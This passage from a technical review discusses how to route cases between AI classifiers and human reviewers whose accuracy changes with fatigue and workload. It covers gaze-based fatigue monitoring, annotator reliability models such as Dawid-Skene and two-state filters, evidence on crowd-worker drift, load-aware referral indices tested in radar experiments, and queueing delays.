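Gaze data also arrive too late to help decide whether to send a radiologist a particular X-ray, because they are recorded while the radiologist reads it. They can help decide whether to ask for a second opinion or where to send the next case. To route the next case, the system would probably have to average over many earlier ones, because gaze varies so much from image to image. At 12 images an hour, an average over 20 images covers 100 minutes, so the system could take well over an hour to detect that a break had helped.

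Finally, the signal has to predict errors better than the time of day and the case count alone, which cost nothing to collect. If two radiologists have each read 80 images by 3 p.m. and one of them slept badly, the time and count are the same for both, but a good signal might differ. A hospital could test this by predicting errors from the hour, the number of cases read, the pace and the image, then checking whether adding the signal improves predictions for new shifts. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton called for large studies that record several simple measures in the same radiologists and compare them with errors in real work. The gaze models above do not meet that need, because each drew on only one to six readers in research sessions.

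### Helping workers or watching them

Grzeszczuk and colleagues acknowledge that staff may fear their employer will use constant monitoring to evaluate them and dismiss some. They recommend introducing monitoring gradually and openly, as a support for workers. They also suggest that records of where people look could help improve the layout of workstations, which would benefit staff directly.

The same recordings can serve several purposes, so good intentions may not be enough to limit their use. Ibragimov told Sjøgren that the aim was not to identify radiologists' errors, but Anikina and colleagues, including Ibragimov, later trained a model to identify them. Such data can also affect people's jobs. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores on seeded threats.

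Penalties could also make the signal less accurate. A radiologist who knows that the system flags unexamined areas can sweep their eyes over the whole lung without paying attention to it. Saccade speed is harder to fake because it isn't under voluntary control, but that also means a tired person can't hide their tiredness. Heart rate may also reveal an illness. A hospital could reduce these risks by showing alerts only to the radiologist, deleting the raw recordings after each shift and barring managers from using the data in appraisals. It would still need a record of alerts and errors to check that the system works, but the record need not include names.

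A hospital that mainly wants to catch missed abnormalities can check the finished reading instead of monitoring radiologists' bodies. *Beyond the First Read* (2025) describes software that compares a radiologist's completed annotations with the chest X-ray and points out areas they may have missed. On a set of simulated errors, it found 78% of the missed abnormalities, and 44% of its alerts were correct. The share of correct alerts would probably be lower in ordinary work, where misses are rarer. This kind of software can help correct a tired radiologist's report, but it doesn't indicate whether a deferral rule should send that radiologist the next case.

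## How can changing reliability be estimated from an annotator's answers?

An annotator's answers provide evidence of their reliability without an eye tracker or smartwatch. Most methods for estimating reliability this way come from crowdsourcing, in which companies and researchers pay many online workers to label the same images or texts. Usually nobody knows the right labels beforehand, so these methods have to estimate the labels and the annotators' accuracy together.

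### One fixed confusion matrix per annotator

The simplest way to combine several answers is a majority vote, which treats all annotators as equally reliable. In the late 1970s Dawid and Skene proposed a model that lets their reliability differ. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, describe it as follows. Each item has a true label $y$ that nobody observes. Each annotator $m$ has a confusion matrix $A_m$, whose entries are

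$$A_m(k',k)=P(\text{annotator } m \text{ answers } k' \mid y=k)$$

If the only labels are "abnormal" and "normal", this matrix contains the annotator's sensitivity and specificity, along with the two matching error rates. The model assumes that annotators err independently of one another once the true label is given. If $d(k)$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $a_m$ is annotator $m$'s answer, then

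$$P(y=k\mid \text{answers})\ \propto\ d(k)\prod_m A_m(a_m,k)$$

Suppose half of a set of X-rays are abnormal. One annotator, who is right 95% of the time, calls an image abnormal. Two others, who are each right 65% of the time, call it normal. A majority vote would label it normal. The model multiplies the odds of "abnormal" by 19 for the first answer and by 0.54 for each of the others, which gives an 85% chance that the image is abnormal.

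In practice the matrices are unknown too. Dawid and Skene estimated them with expectation-maximisation, which usually starts from the majority vote and then repeats two steps until the estimates settle:

1. Treat the current matrices as correct, and calculate the probability of each possible label for each item.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and recalculate each annotator's matrix. An image that is 85% likely to be abnormal counts as 0.85 of an abnormal image and 0.15 of a normal one.

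If $q_n(k)$ is the current probability that item $n$ has label $k$, the second step is

$$A_m(k',k)=\frac{\sum_n q_n(k)\,\mathbb{I}[m\text{ answered }k'\text{ on item }n]}{\sum_n q_n(k)}$$

where both sums run over all the items that the annotator labelled. This is where the assumption of a fixed annotator enters, because the order of the items makes no difference to the sums. An annotator who is right 95% of the time in the first half of a session and 75% in the second can get the same matrix as one who is right 85% of the time throughout.

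If the first annotator in the example is tired and right only 75% of the time, the chance that the image is abnormal falls from 85% to 47%, so "normal" becomes the more likely label.

Estimating a separate matrix for each stage of a session takes a lot of data. With 20 annotators and ten possible labels, a single matrix per annotator gives 1,800 free values in total. Splitting the session into ten stages would raise that to 18,000. Models of changing reliability therefore often track a single number for each annotator and restrict how it can change.

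### How fast can accuracy move?

*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) uses a particle filter. The filter keeps many guesses ("particles") about an annotator's current accuracy and moves each one by a small random amount at every step. When an answer arrives, the filter gives more weight to the guesses under which that answer was likely. The system uses the estimated accuracies to decide whom to ask next. This method tracked annotators' accuracy well without any known correct answers, and it produced better labels than asking every annotator about every item and taking a majority vote.

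These random steps let accuracy drift up or down. If a typical step is one percentage point, accuracy will typically have moved by about ten points after 100 answers. Larger steps let the filter react sooner to a real change, but they also make it react more to chance variation in the answers.

Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, object that this approach applies the same rule of movement to every annotator and that its evidence comes entirely from simulation. Their own model learns a separate rule for each worker:

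$$x_t=c+\varphi x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad P(\text{answer } t \text{ is right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x_t}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the worker's hidden state, $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, and $c$ and $\varphi$ are the numbers the model learns. If $\varphi$ is between 0 and 1, the state tends to return to a long-run level of $c/(1-\varphi)$. If a worker with a long-run accuracy of 90% and a $\varphi$ of 0.9 drops to 60% accuracy, the model predicts a recovery to about 79% after seven more answers and 88% after 20. With a $\varphi$ of 0.99, getting halfway back would take about 69 answers. The model therefore suits temporary lapses better than tiredness that keeps building up through a shift.

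Jung and colleagues tested the model on 63 workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries, with an average of 163 answers each. The model's labels were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for labels from predictions based on running accuracy (the share of all earlier answers that were right) and 59% for the workers' own labels.

Both methods could skip predictions when uncertain, so part of the gain comes from leaving out difficult cases. In a related test, the model's accuracy was 65% when it had to predict every answer and 82% when it could skip the most uncertain ones. Running accuracy is also easy to beat, because after 150 answers each new one barely changes it. Accuracy over the last 20 answers would have been harder to beat.

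Using the model also requires knowing whether the worker's earlier answers were right. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease later explored using only a few known answers, either at the start or at intervals. In *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions*, Yin and Chen compared seven models that also account for payments, since pay, like learning and boredom, can change the quality of work within a session.

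*Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (Tu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that attention rises as a worker gets used to the task, peaks and then falls, and that the quality of the answers follows it. Its main version describes attention with a Poisson curve, in which a single number sets both when attention peaks and how quickly it then fades. This curve cannot represent attention recovering after a break.

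Allowing for attention raised the accuracy of the combined labels by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points on four datasets. However, Tu and colleagues had simulated the workers' answers using the same kinds of curve, so the results show that the model can recover such a pattern if it exists, not that real workers follow it.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) sets in advance how fast an annotator's performance declines. In one example, performance worsens by 2% every 50 annotations. A system that relied on such a rule would take work away from people who were still doing it well.

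### A filter with two states

A simpler model assumes that an annotator is either alert or tired. Suppose they err on 5% of items when alert and 25% when tired, and that there is a 20% chance they are tired now. If they make a known error, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{tired}\mid\text{error})=\frac{0.20\times0.25}{0.20\times0.25+0.80\times0.05}\approx 0.56$$

A correct answer lowers the chance that the annotator is tired from 20% to about 16%. An error is much stronger evidence. It multiplies the odds of tiredness by 5, while a correct answer multiplies them by 0.79, so it takes about seven correct answers to cancel one error.

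The annotator can also change state between answers. Suppose that after each answer an alert annotator has a 1% chance of becoming tired and a tired one has a 4% chance of recovering. Spells of tiredness then last 25 answers on average. If the annotator is tired with probability $p$ after an answer, the probability just before the next one is $0.96p+0.01(1-p)$. The filter applies this formula between answers and Bayes' rule after each answer.

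| Known results so far | Chance the annotator is tired | Expected accuracy on the next item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 91% |
| One correct answer | 16% | 92% |
| Ten correct answers | 5% | 94% |
| One error | 56% | 84% |
| Two errors in a row | 85% | 79% |
| Two errors, then five correct answers | 47% | 86% |
| Two errors, then ten correct answers | 19% | 91% |

The filter reacts quickly to errors and slowly to recovery. It also requires a record of which answers were wrong, which in a workplace might require items whose correct answers are already known. If the annotator's answers can only be compared with those of a colleague who is right 90% of the time, each disagreement might be the colleague's mistake. On a task with two possible labels, one disagreement would then raise the estimated chance that the annotator is tired from 20% to only 35%.

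### Do crowd workers drift?

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) examined millions of annotations that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had made over three to nine months. Average accuracy hardly changed among workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, although the researchers had expected workers to get worse over time.

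| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' accuracy rose or fell by about three points on average. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the majority of other workers, whose answer matched the researchers' own judgement on 98.2% of 1,000 items they checked.

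Workers began to vary their writing less, and they checked answers about 25% faster. About 7% of those describing images came to reuse generic phrases true of almost any picture. Measuring accuracy can't detect that kind of decline in effort, because the descriptions were still correct.

Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to an accuracy threshold of either 70% or 96% for their work to be accepted. Some workers could see their own rating and others could not. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, but the groups differed in who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the higher threshold and could see their rating, 200 stopped after it fell below 96%.

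A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when every worker was assumed to perform like the average worker. For a system with many annotators, knowing who is answering may therefore be more useful than knowing how long they have been working.

The evidence for drift comes from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Mou and colleagues compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the second 100. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for eighteen workers, nine of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks. Other workers remained accurate on the same images, so the images did not cause the decline. One of the nine fell to about 15% accuracy for around 20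 images and then recovered.

Both findings can be true, partly because declines in CIFAR-10H were so rare. If all 18 people had lost 20 points, the average across the 2,571 would have fallen by only 0.14 points. The studies also cover different periods. Hata and colleagues measured time as a share of all the tasks a worker ever did, and the typical image describer worked for about 23 hours in total. If workers began every session at 95% and ended it at 85%, but their sessions started at different points in that total, the average would stay flat at 90%.

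Workers in the Hata study could also stop whenever they felt tired, so the data may be missing some of the worst answers they would have given had they continued. A radiologist in the middle of a shift usually can't leave, so the crowd workers' stable accuracy is weak evidence that radiologists' accuracy will be stable.

### Why extreme cases overstate drift

Some of the accuracy losses in CIFAR-10H may be partly due to chance. If every annotator had a constant accuracy of 94.9%, the average in the dataset, we would expect about one of the 2,571 to show a loss of more than ten points by chance. The number expected by chance would really be higher, because some annotators are less accurate than average and their scores fluctuate more. Chance probably doesn't explain all 18 losses, and it can't explain a fall to 15%.

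Luck also exaggerates real declines. If the true accuracy of 1,000 annotators fell from 95% to 90% between two sets of 100 images, about 70 of them would show a loss of more than ten points, because they were lucky on the first set and unlucky on the second. A researcher who studied only those 70 would report a loss more than twice the true one.

Mou and colleagues then chose three of the 18 annotators to imitate in simulations because their curves had distinct shapes. This choice is reasonable for testing whether a system can follow drift, but it is weak evidence of how much a typical annotator drifts. A fairer estimate would count people who improved by more than ten points as well as those who got worse. To measure the size of the losses, one could select annotators using only their odd-numbered images and calculate the loss from their even-numbered ones, because luck on the first set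 would not carry over to the second.

### Short breaks

If tiredness causes the decline, a break should reverse it, as it did for Mackworth's observers. In the best-known test of this in crowd work, Dai and colleagues (2015) gave workers "micro-diversions", small pieces of entertainment between tasks. Workers stayed longer, but the quality of their work did not change. In the threshold experiment, too, conditions affected how long people stayed more than how accurately they worked.

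People may also end their breaks too soon. Hata and colleagues cite research in which people misjudged how much rest they needed, recovered only partly and did worse when they returned. To measure how breaks affect accuracy, researchers need to randomize who gets one and when. Workers who choose to pause may be more tired than those who carry on, which would make breaks look less helpful than they are.

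A filter can use the result of such an experiment. In the two-state example, suppose a break restores 80% of tired annotators. If an annotator takes a break just after an error, the chance that they are tired falls from 56% to 11% before they answer anything else. Without that information, the filter's estimate would fall that far only after a run of correct answers.

### A tired annotator or harder items?

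A fall in accuracy late in a session can mean that the annotator got worse or that the items got harder. Suppose the chance of a correct answer depends on the annotator's state at position $t$, written $a_t$, minus the difficulty of item $i$, written $b_i$:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_t-b_i)}}$$

If everyone sees the items in the same order, item 150 always comes at position 150. Lowering everyone's state at that position by one unit has the same effect on their answers as making the item one unit harder, so no amount of data from that order can separate the two.

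Randomising the order of items for each annotator helps separate changes in reliability from changes in item difficulty, because each item then appears early for some people and late for others. Even with a single annotator, a random order makes early and late items equally hard on average. If the order can't be random, it helps to have other people label the same items at different points in their sessions.

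In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. In the later batches, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and the annotators agreed with each other less. The study describes this as a sign of "autopilot", in which people repeat a label without thinking.

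But runs of identical answers also get longer when one label becomes more common. With three equally common labels in random order, the average run is 1.5 answers long. If the true shares change to 60%, 25% and 15%, the average rises to 1.8, even for an annotator who makes no mistakes. The falling agreement makes inattention more plausible, though more ambiguous texts would also lower agreement.

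*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used better safeguards. Two annotators labelled passages from research papers, partly according to whether they found the writing annoying. The passages came in random order, and 80 appeared twice without the annotators being told. One annotator gave 61 of the 80 the same label both times, and the other gave 67 the same label. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and there was no significant trend in either direction.

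The second annotator called more passages annoying in the second batch than in the first. Among passages from 2026 papers, the share rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. The share stayed flat within each batch, and the annotator labelled the batches on different days, so the change looks more like a new standard than growing tiredness. The order was random, so such a change should affect all groups of papers about equally, which makes comparisons between groups more reliable than the overall rate. However, hidden repeats measure consistency, so they don't detect a mistake that an annotator makes both times.

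Agreement between annotators can mislead in a similar way if they all drift together. Suppose two mammogram readers both become stricter, so that their sensitivity falls from 83% to 73% and their specificity rises from 77% to 86%. If 1% of images are abnormal and the readers err independently, they will agree on 76% of images, up from 65%, while missing more cancers. A model based on agreement alone would treat this change as an improvement. Tracking the full confusion matrix could reveal the change, but with so few abnormal images, it would take a long time to estimate the readers' sensitivity.

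Algorithmic triage makes changing reliability harder to estimate, because most cases get only one human answer and urgent cases can't wait for a random position in the queue. The deferral rule also changes the mix of cases a reader sees, which changes their measured accuracy. A hospital could reduce the problem by having two radiologists read a small random sample of non-urgent images at different points in their shifts, whatever the rule recommends for those images.

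## How many cases should go to a human who errs more under load?

A hospital that knows how its radiologists' accuracy changes with workload still has to decide how many cases to send them. If accuracy falls as the number rises, each extra case makes a radiologist slightly worse at all the others. The best number may therefore be lower than it would seem from comparing the radiologist with the algorithm one case at a time. Most deferral methods that limit the number of cases don't account for this. They set a cap, assume the radiologist is equally accurate at any number of cases up to it, and choose only which cases to send.

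### Caps that leave accuracy fixed

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, studied a cap on the share of cases that go to a human. They proved that the best rule defers a case to the human when the AI's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold. The threshold is zero if the cap allows the human to take every case where the AI's expected loss is higher, and otherwise just high enough to respect the cap.

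Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, extended this to several people and AI models, each with a fixed share of the work. Their rule subtracts a "shadow price" from the expected accuracy of each person or model and gives the case to the one with the highest result. Suppose a radiologist in heavy demand has a shadow price of eight percentage points and the AI has a shadow price of zero. If the radiologist is 95% likely to be right on a case and the AI 90%, the AI gets it, because the radiologist's result is only 87. The system learns the shadow prices as it assigns cases, raising the price for any person or model that has received more than its share.

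Staff also have different schedules and days off. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) therefore caps the number of cases each person can receive in each batch. Its system estimates how likely each person is to err on each case, then searches for the assignment of the whole batch with the lowest expected cost of errors. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced that cost by 8.4% on average.

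Some of these researchers cite fatigue as a reason for the cap. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) describes a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. Its method lets a designer set a minimum and maximum share of cases for each expert during training. However, it treats the expert as equally accurate at both limits, so it can't help the designer choose the maximum.

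*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) assumes that the human reviewer is always right. Under that assumption, if the human can review only some cases, overall accuracy is highest when those are the cases where the AI's probability is closest to 50%.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that, if human accuracy is fixed, the lowest achievable cost never rises as the budget for human review grows, although each additional case reduces it by no more than the one before. A designer who assumed fixed accuracy would therefore limit human review only because it takes time and money.

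### Spreading a fixed amount of effort

Raghu and colleagues model human error as $f(x,k)$, where $x$ is the case and $k$ is the effort spent on it, and they fix the total effort available. Every case the algorithm takes therefore frees effort for the rest. If there are enough doctors to read every image once and the algorithm takes half of them, two doctors can read each remaining image.

Raghu and colleagues choose the algorithm's cases by subtracting the algorithm's expected error on each case from the human error at the new level of effort. The algorithm takes the cases with the largest differences. Since the level of effort depends on how many cases the algorithm takes, they repeat the calculation for different numbers of cases and keep the best result.

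They tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors check for eye damage caused by diabetes. Individual doctors erred on about 5.5% of images and the algorithm on about 4%. The best combination of the two erred on about 3.5%, even though doctors were more accurate than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images. Part of the improvement came from having several doctors read the images that the algorithm left to them.

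Effort can also mean time. A radiologist with an hour can spend six minutes on each of ten cases or three minutes on each of 20, so when time is fixed, accuracy depends on the number of cases. Raghu and colleagues mention this interpretation, but their data contain separate readings by several doctors, not readings by one doctor at different speeds. A second doctor may notice something that the first would have missed even with more time.

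Evidence on reading time itself is weaker. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of CT scans of the colon, found that radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal also detected more polyps. Each 16% increase in time went with a 1% increase in the detection rate. But this compares different radiologists, and the slower ones may be more careful, so it doesn't show how many more polyps a particular radiologist would miss by hurrying.

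### Ten cases and one radiologist

An invented example shows how load changes the best number of cases to refer. An AI and a radiologist share ten cases, and the radiologist has one hour for all the cases the AI refers. If the AI refers $w$ cases, the radiologist errs on each with probability $0.05+0.02w$. The AI's own error probabilities on the ten cases are 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. All errors are equally bad, so the AI should refer the $w$ cases it is most likely to get wrong.

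The last column of the table shows what a designer would expect after measuring the radiologist's error rate at four cases an hour (13%) and assuming that it never changes.

| Cases referred | Radiologist's error rate | Errors the AI would make on them | Errors the radiologist makes | Errors avoided | Errors avoided if the rate stayed at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
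| 4 | 13% | 1.50 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 15% | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 17% | 1.95 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| 7 | 19% | 2.05 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 25% | 2.13 | 2.50 | −0.37 | 0.83 |

The best number of cases to refer is five. On the sixth case, the radiologist's error probability would be 0.17 and the AI's 0.20, so referring it avoids 0.03 expected errors on that case. But it also raises the radiologist's error probability on each of the other five by 0.02, which adds 0.10 expected errors, for a net increase of 0.07.

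Measuring the radiologist's accuracy again doesn't solve this problem. A standard deferral rule that assumes a 13% error rate refers the six cases on which the AI's error probability is higher than 13%. The radiologist's error rate then rises to 17%. If the designer updates the rule to 17%, it still refers all six cases, because the AI's lowest error probability among them is 20%. The rule now uses the correct error rate, but it still doesn't account for how each referral raises the radiologist's error rate on the other referred cases.

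To be worth referring, the $w$-th case must make up for the harm to the $w-1$ cases already referred. The AI's error probability on it must therefore be higher than

$$0.05+0.02w+0.02(w-1)=0.03+0.04w$$

This is 0.23 for the fifth case and 0.27 for the sixth. The extra $0.02(w-1)$ works like a shadow price, except that it comes from the harm to other cases rather than from a limit on the radiologist's time.

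A method with a cap of five would have chosen the same five cases, so designers can keep using capped methods if they know how accuracy depends on load and set the cap to match. But the best cap varies from batch to batch. If the AI had an error probability of 0.40 on all ten cases, referring nine would be best and would avoid 1.53 errors, while a cap of five would avoid only 1.25.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital that considered moving 96 of its radiologists' 480 daily images to the AI. Suppose the lighter load lowers the radiologists' error rate on the remaining 384 by half a percentage point, which prevents about 1.9 errors a day. The move then reduces total errors as long as the AI's error rate on the 96 is less than two percentage points above the radiologists' previous rate.

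### The referral index

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan solve this problem in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) for any relationship between load and accuracy, and for misses and false alarms that are weighted differently. They published an early version of the result in *Decision Referrals in Human-Automation Teams* (2021).

In the model, the AI first estimates the probability $p$ that each case in a whole batch is positive (for example, a cancer or a hostile aircraft). It then decides some cases and refers the other $w$ to a human. The human's true positive rate (sensitivity), $T(w)$, and false positive rate (one minus specificity), $F(w)$, both depend on this load. A miss costs $c_{fn}$, a false alarm costs $c_{fp}$, and each referral costs $c_r$. The general version can also assign costs to correct answers, but here those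 costs are zero.

If the AI decides a case itself, it chooses the answer with the lower expected cost:

$$\Gamma^a(p)=\min\{\,p\,c_{fn},\ (1-p)\,c_{fp}\,\}$$

If it refers the case as one of $w$, the expected cost is

$$\Gamma^h(p,w)=c_r+p\,(1-T(w))\,c_{fn}+(1-p)\,F(w)\,c_{fp}$$

The referral index is the difference between the two, which is how much the system expects to save by referring the case:

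$$R(p,w)=\Gamma^a(p)-\Gamma^h(p,w)$$

The proof that the AI should refer the $w$ cases with the highest indices is short. If $\mathcal N$ is the set of referred cases, the total expected cost is

$$J=\sum_{k\notin\mathcal N}\Gamma^a(p_k)+\sum_{k\in\mathcal N}\Gamma^h(p_k,w)=\sum_{\text{all }k}\Gamma^a(p_k)-\sum_{k\in\mathcal N}R(p_k,w)$$

The first sum on the right is the expected loss if the AI decided every case, so it doesn't depend on which cases the AI refers. To minimise the total expected loss, the AI must make the second sum as large as possible. When $w$ is fixed, a case's index doesn't depend on which other cases are referred, so the AI refers the $w$ cases with the largest indices.

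To choose $w$, the system calculates all the indices for each possible value and adds up the $w$ largest. It then picks the $w$ with the highest total. A batch of 20 cases has more than a million possible subsets, but the system only needs to compare 21 totals. In the ten-case example, each index is the AI's error probability minus the radiologist's, and each total is the number of errors avoided.

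The system has to recalculate the indices for each $w$ because the order of the cases can change with the load. Suppose a miss carries a loss of 12, a false alarm a loss of 8 and a referral no loss. Under a light load, the human finds 87% of positives and raises false alarms on 4.6% of negatives. Under a heavy load, these figures are 70% and 15%.

| Probability that the case is positive | Index under a light load | Index under a heavy load |
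|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.87 | 1.68 |
| 0.4 | 3.96 | 2.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.04 | 1.60 |

The case at 0.4 comes first under both loads. It is the hardest for the AI to decide, because "positive" and "negative" have the same expected cost there. (If misses and false alarms had equal costs, this point would be 0.5, as in Muric and Minton's rule.) The case at 0.5 comes second under the light load but third under the heavy one, because the human then misses many more positives and this case is more likely to be positive.

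The proof doesn't require accuracy to fall steadily with load. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) models an operator's awareness of the situation as highest at a moderate workload, since people with too little to do may also lose attention. The method still works in that case if the system checks every possible $w$ instead of stopping as soon as the total falls.

### Two experiments with a radar screen

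Kaza and colleagues tested the method with volunteers, who classified moving objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. Clicking on an object showed its speed, altitude, origin and other details. The volunteers had a decision tree, and anyone who followed it correctly would find 87% of the hostile objects and raise false alarms on 4.6% of the others. Each object took about 9 to 15 seconds, so a volunteer could classify 8 to 13 in a two-minute round.

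The first experiment measured how accuracy depended on load. Each volunteer completed 24 rounds, with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in random order, and could rest between rounds. When time ran out, the software labelled any unfinished objects at random. Of the 28 volunteers, the researchers kept the 18 who had completed at least 55% of their objects. They estimated true and false positive rates at the four loads and interpolated linearly for the loads in between.

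The second experiment compared two ways of referring objects, using 15 new volunteers, 14 of whom provided valid data. The researchers created 12 batches of 30 objects and gave the AI a simpler decision tree, which found 81% of hostile objects and raised false alarms on 18% of the others. The volunteers classified the referred objects from each batch twice, once under each policy, in 24 rounds in random order:

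- **The optimal policy** used the referral index to choose both the number of objects and which ones to refer. The number rarely exceeded nine.
- **The blind policy** used the same load measurements to choose the best constant number, which was seven, and then picked the objects at random.

The optimal policy led to lower costs ($t=25.61$, $p=1.6\times10^{-12}$). A t-statistic this large means that the difference was very consistent from person to person, but not necessarily large. Part of that consistency probably comes from the design, since the AI decided at least 21 of the 30 objects in nearly every round, and so much of the cost didn't depend on the volunteer.

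### Was it the load model that helped?

Because both policies used the same load measurements, the experiment shows the value of choosing cases well but not of modelling load. A better test of the load model would compare the optimal policy with one that also refers the most useful objects but assumes that people are equally accurate at any load. Since the volunteers' decision tree was considerably more accurate than the AI's, such a policy might refer far more objects than anyone could finish in two minutes.

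Kaza and colleagues' simulations suggest that adjusting the number of cases referred from each batch may add little. They simulated 25 settings with 2,000 batches of 20 cases each. The optimal policy's cost was at least 15% lower than the blind policy's in every setting. But a third policy, which used the load model to set a constant number of referrals and the index to pick the cases, did almost as well as the optimal one. The optimal number varied little between batches in these simulations, so the gap could be larger where batches differ more. A constant number also helps avoid sudden changes in workload, which can cause stress that the simulations didn't include.

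The measured effect of load may also partly reflect the random labels. Kaza and colleagues found that a very simple model came within 0.1 of the rates they measured. In this model, a person classifies ten objects in two minutes by following the tree correctly, and the software labels the rest by tossing a coin. Under this model, people with a higher load run out of time but don't become less accurate.

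The table shows the rates this model gives, and what they would be if the AI labelled the unfinished objects instead.

| Objects assigned | Hostile objects found, coin tosses | False alarms, coin tosses | Hostile objects found, AI labels | False alarms, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 9 | 87% | 5% | 87% | 5% |
| 12 | 81% | 12% | 86% | 7% |
| 15 | 75% | 20% | 85% | 9% |

With the AI as a fallback, most of the decline disappears. The real decline would be somewhat larger, because the AI refers the objects it classifies with the least confidence. A margin of 0.1 is wide, though, compared with a predicted fall of 12 percentage points in the share of hostile objects found. The volunteers may also have made more mistakes when hurrying, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The distinction matters for deferral because a system can identify and reassign unfinished cases but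 can't detect which finished ones are wrong.

Leaving out ten of the 28 volunteers probably made the effect of load look smaller, since those who completed the fewest objects would have had the most coin tosses. An employer can't leave out its slower staff, and it can't easily measure each person separately either. Each volunteer saw only 36 objects at the lowest load, which is too few to estimate one person's accuracy precisely.

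### When cases differ in difficulty

Kaza and colleagues assume that at a given load, the human is equally likely to recognise any positive case. But in medicine, images that are hard for the AI are often hard for radiologists too. Suppose the radiologist in the ten-case example errs twice as often as assumed on the five cases the AI is least sure about. Referring all five would then avoid only 0.25 errors instead of 1.00, and the best number to refer would fall to three, which would avoid 0.54.

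The method can handle this if the designer estimates the human's error for each case at each load. The proof still works because, with $w$ fixed, each case's index doesn't depend on the others. But estimating these error rates takes much more data than estimating two curves for the whole team.

The proof fails if it matters which cases go together. Difficult cases take longer, so five complicated scans put a radiologist under more time pressure than five simple ones. The radar experiments avoided this problem by using objects that took about the same number of steps to classify. A deferral rule tends to refer difficult cases, so a hospital that measured the effect of load on ordinary lists would probably underestimate it on referred ones. The hospital could plan in minutes instead of cases, but it would then need to predict how long each case will take.

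Kaza and colleagues' model assumes that the human ignores the fact that the AI referred the case. But readers may adjust their criterion when triage makes positive cases more common, so a hospital should measure $T(w)$ and $F(w)$ on referred cases, with the AI in use.

The model also assumes that fatigue doesn't carry over from one batch to the next. The volunteers could rest before every round, so fatigue had little chance to build up as it might over a shift. In Zhang and colleagues' model, by contrast, each deferred case affects accuracy on later ones. The AI also received all 30 objects before it referred any, but a hospital's X-rays arrive throughout the day, so choosing the best ones to refer may mean making some patients wait.

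## What happens when cases wait in a queue for human review?

When cases arrive throughout the day, as in a hospital or on a social media platform, those the AI refers have to wait until a reviewer is free. Each referral can delay later ones, and reviewers who face a long backlog may change how they work.

### Why waits grow so steeply

Three quantities describe a simple review queue. The arrival rate, $\lambda$, is the number of cases the AI refers per hour. The service rate, $\mu$, is the number the reviewer can finish per hour. Utilisation, $\rho=\lambda/\mu$, is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If cases arrive faster than the reviewer can finish them, the backlog grows without limit.

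Below that point, if cases arrive at random times and one reviewer takes them one by one, the average wait before a review starts is

$$W=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times\frac{1+c^2}{2}\times\frac{1}{\mu}$$

where $c^2$ is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. Suppose a radiologist takes five minutes per image on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes, so that $\mu$ is 12 and $c^2$ is 1.

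| Images referred per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 0.5 |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 2.3 |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes | 8.1 |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes | 18.1 |

Going from 9 to 10.8 images an hour adds 20% more work but triples the wait, because the radiologist has so little spare time to catch up. If ten extra images arrive at once, a radiologist at 50% utilisation has room for six more an hour and clears them in under two hours. At 90% there is room for only 1.2 more an hour, so clearing them takes more than eight hours. (These are long-run averages. A shift that starts with an empty list would usually end before waits reached the last row.)

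In the formula, waits also depend on how much reading times vary. If every image took exactly five minutes, the waits would be half as long. So a deferral rule that refers a mixture of quick checks and very difficult cases will create longer queues than you would expect from the average reading time alone.

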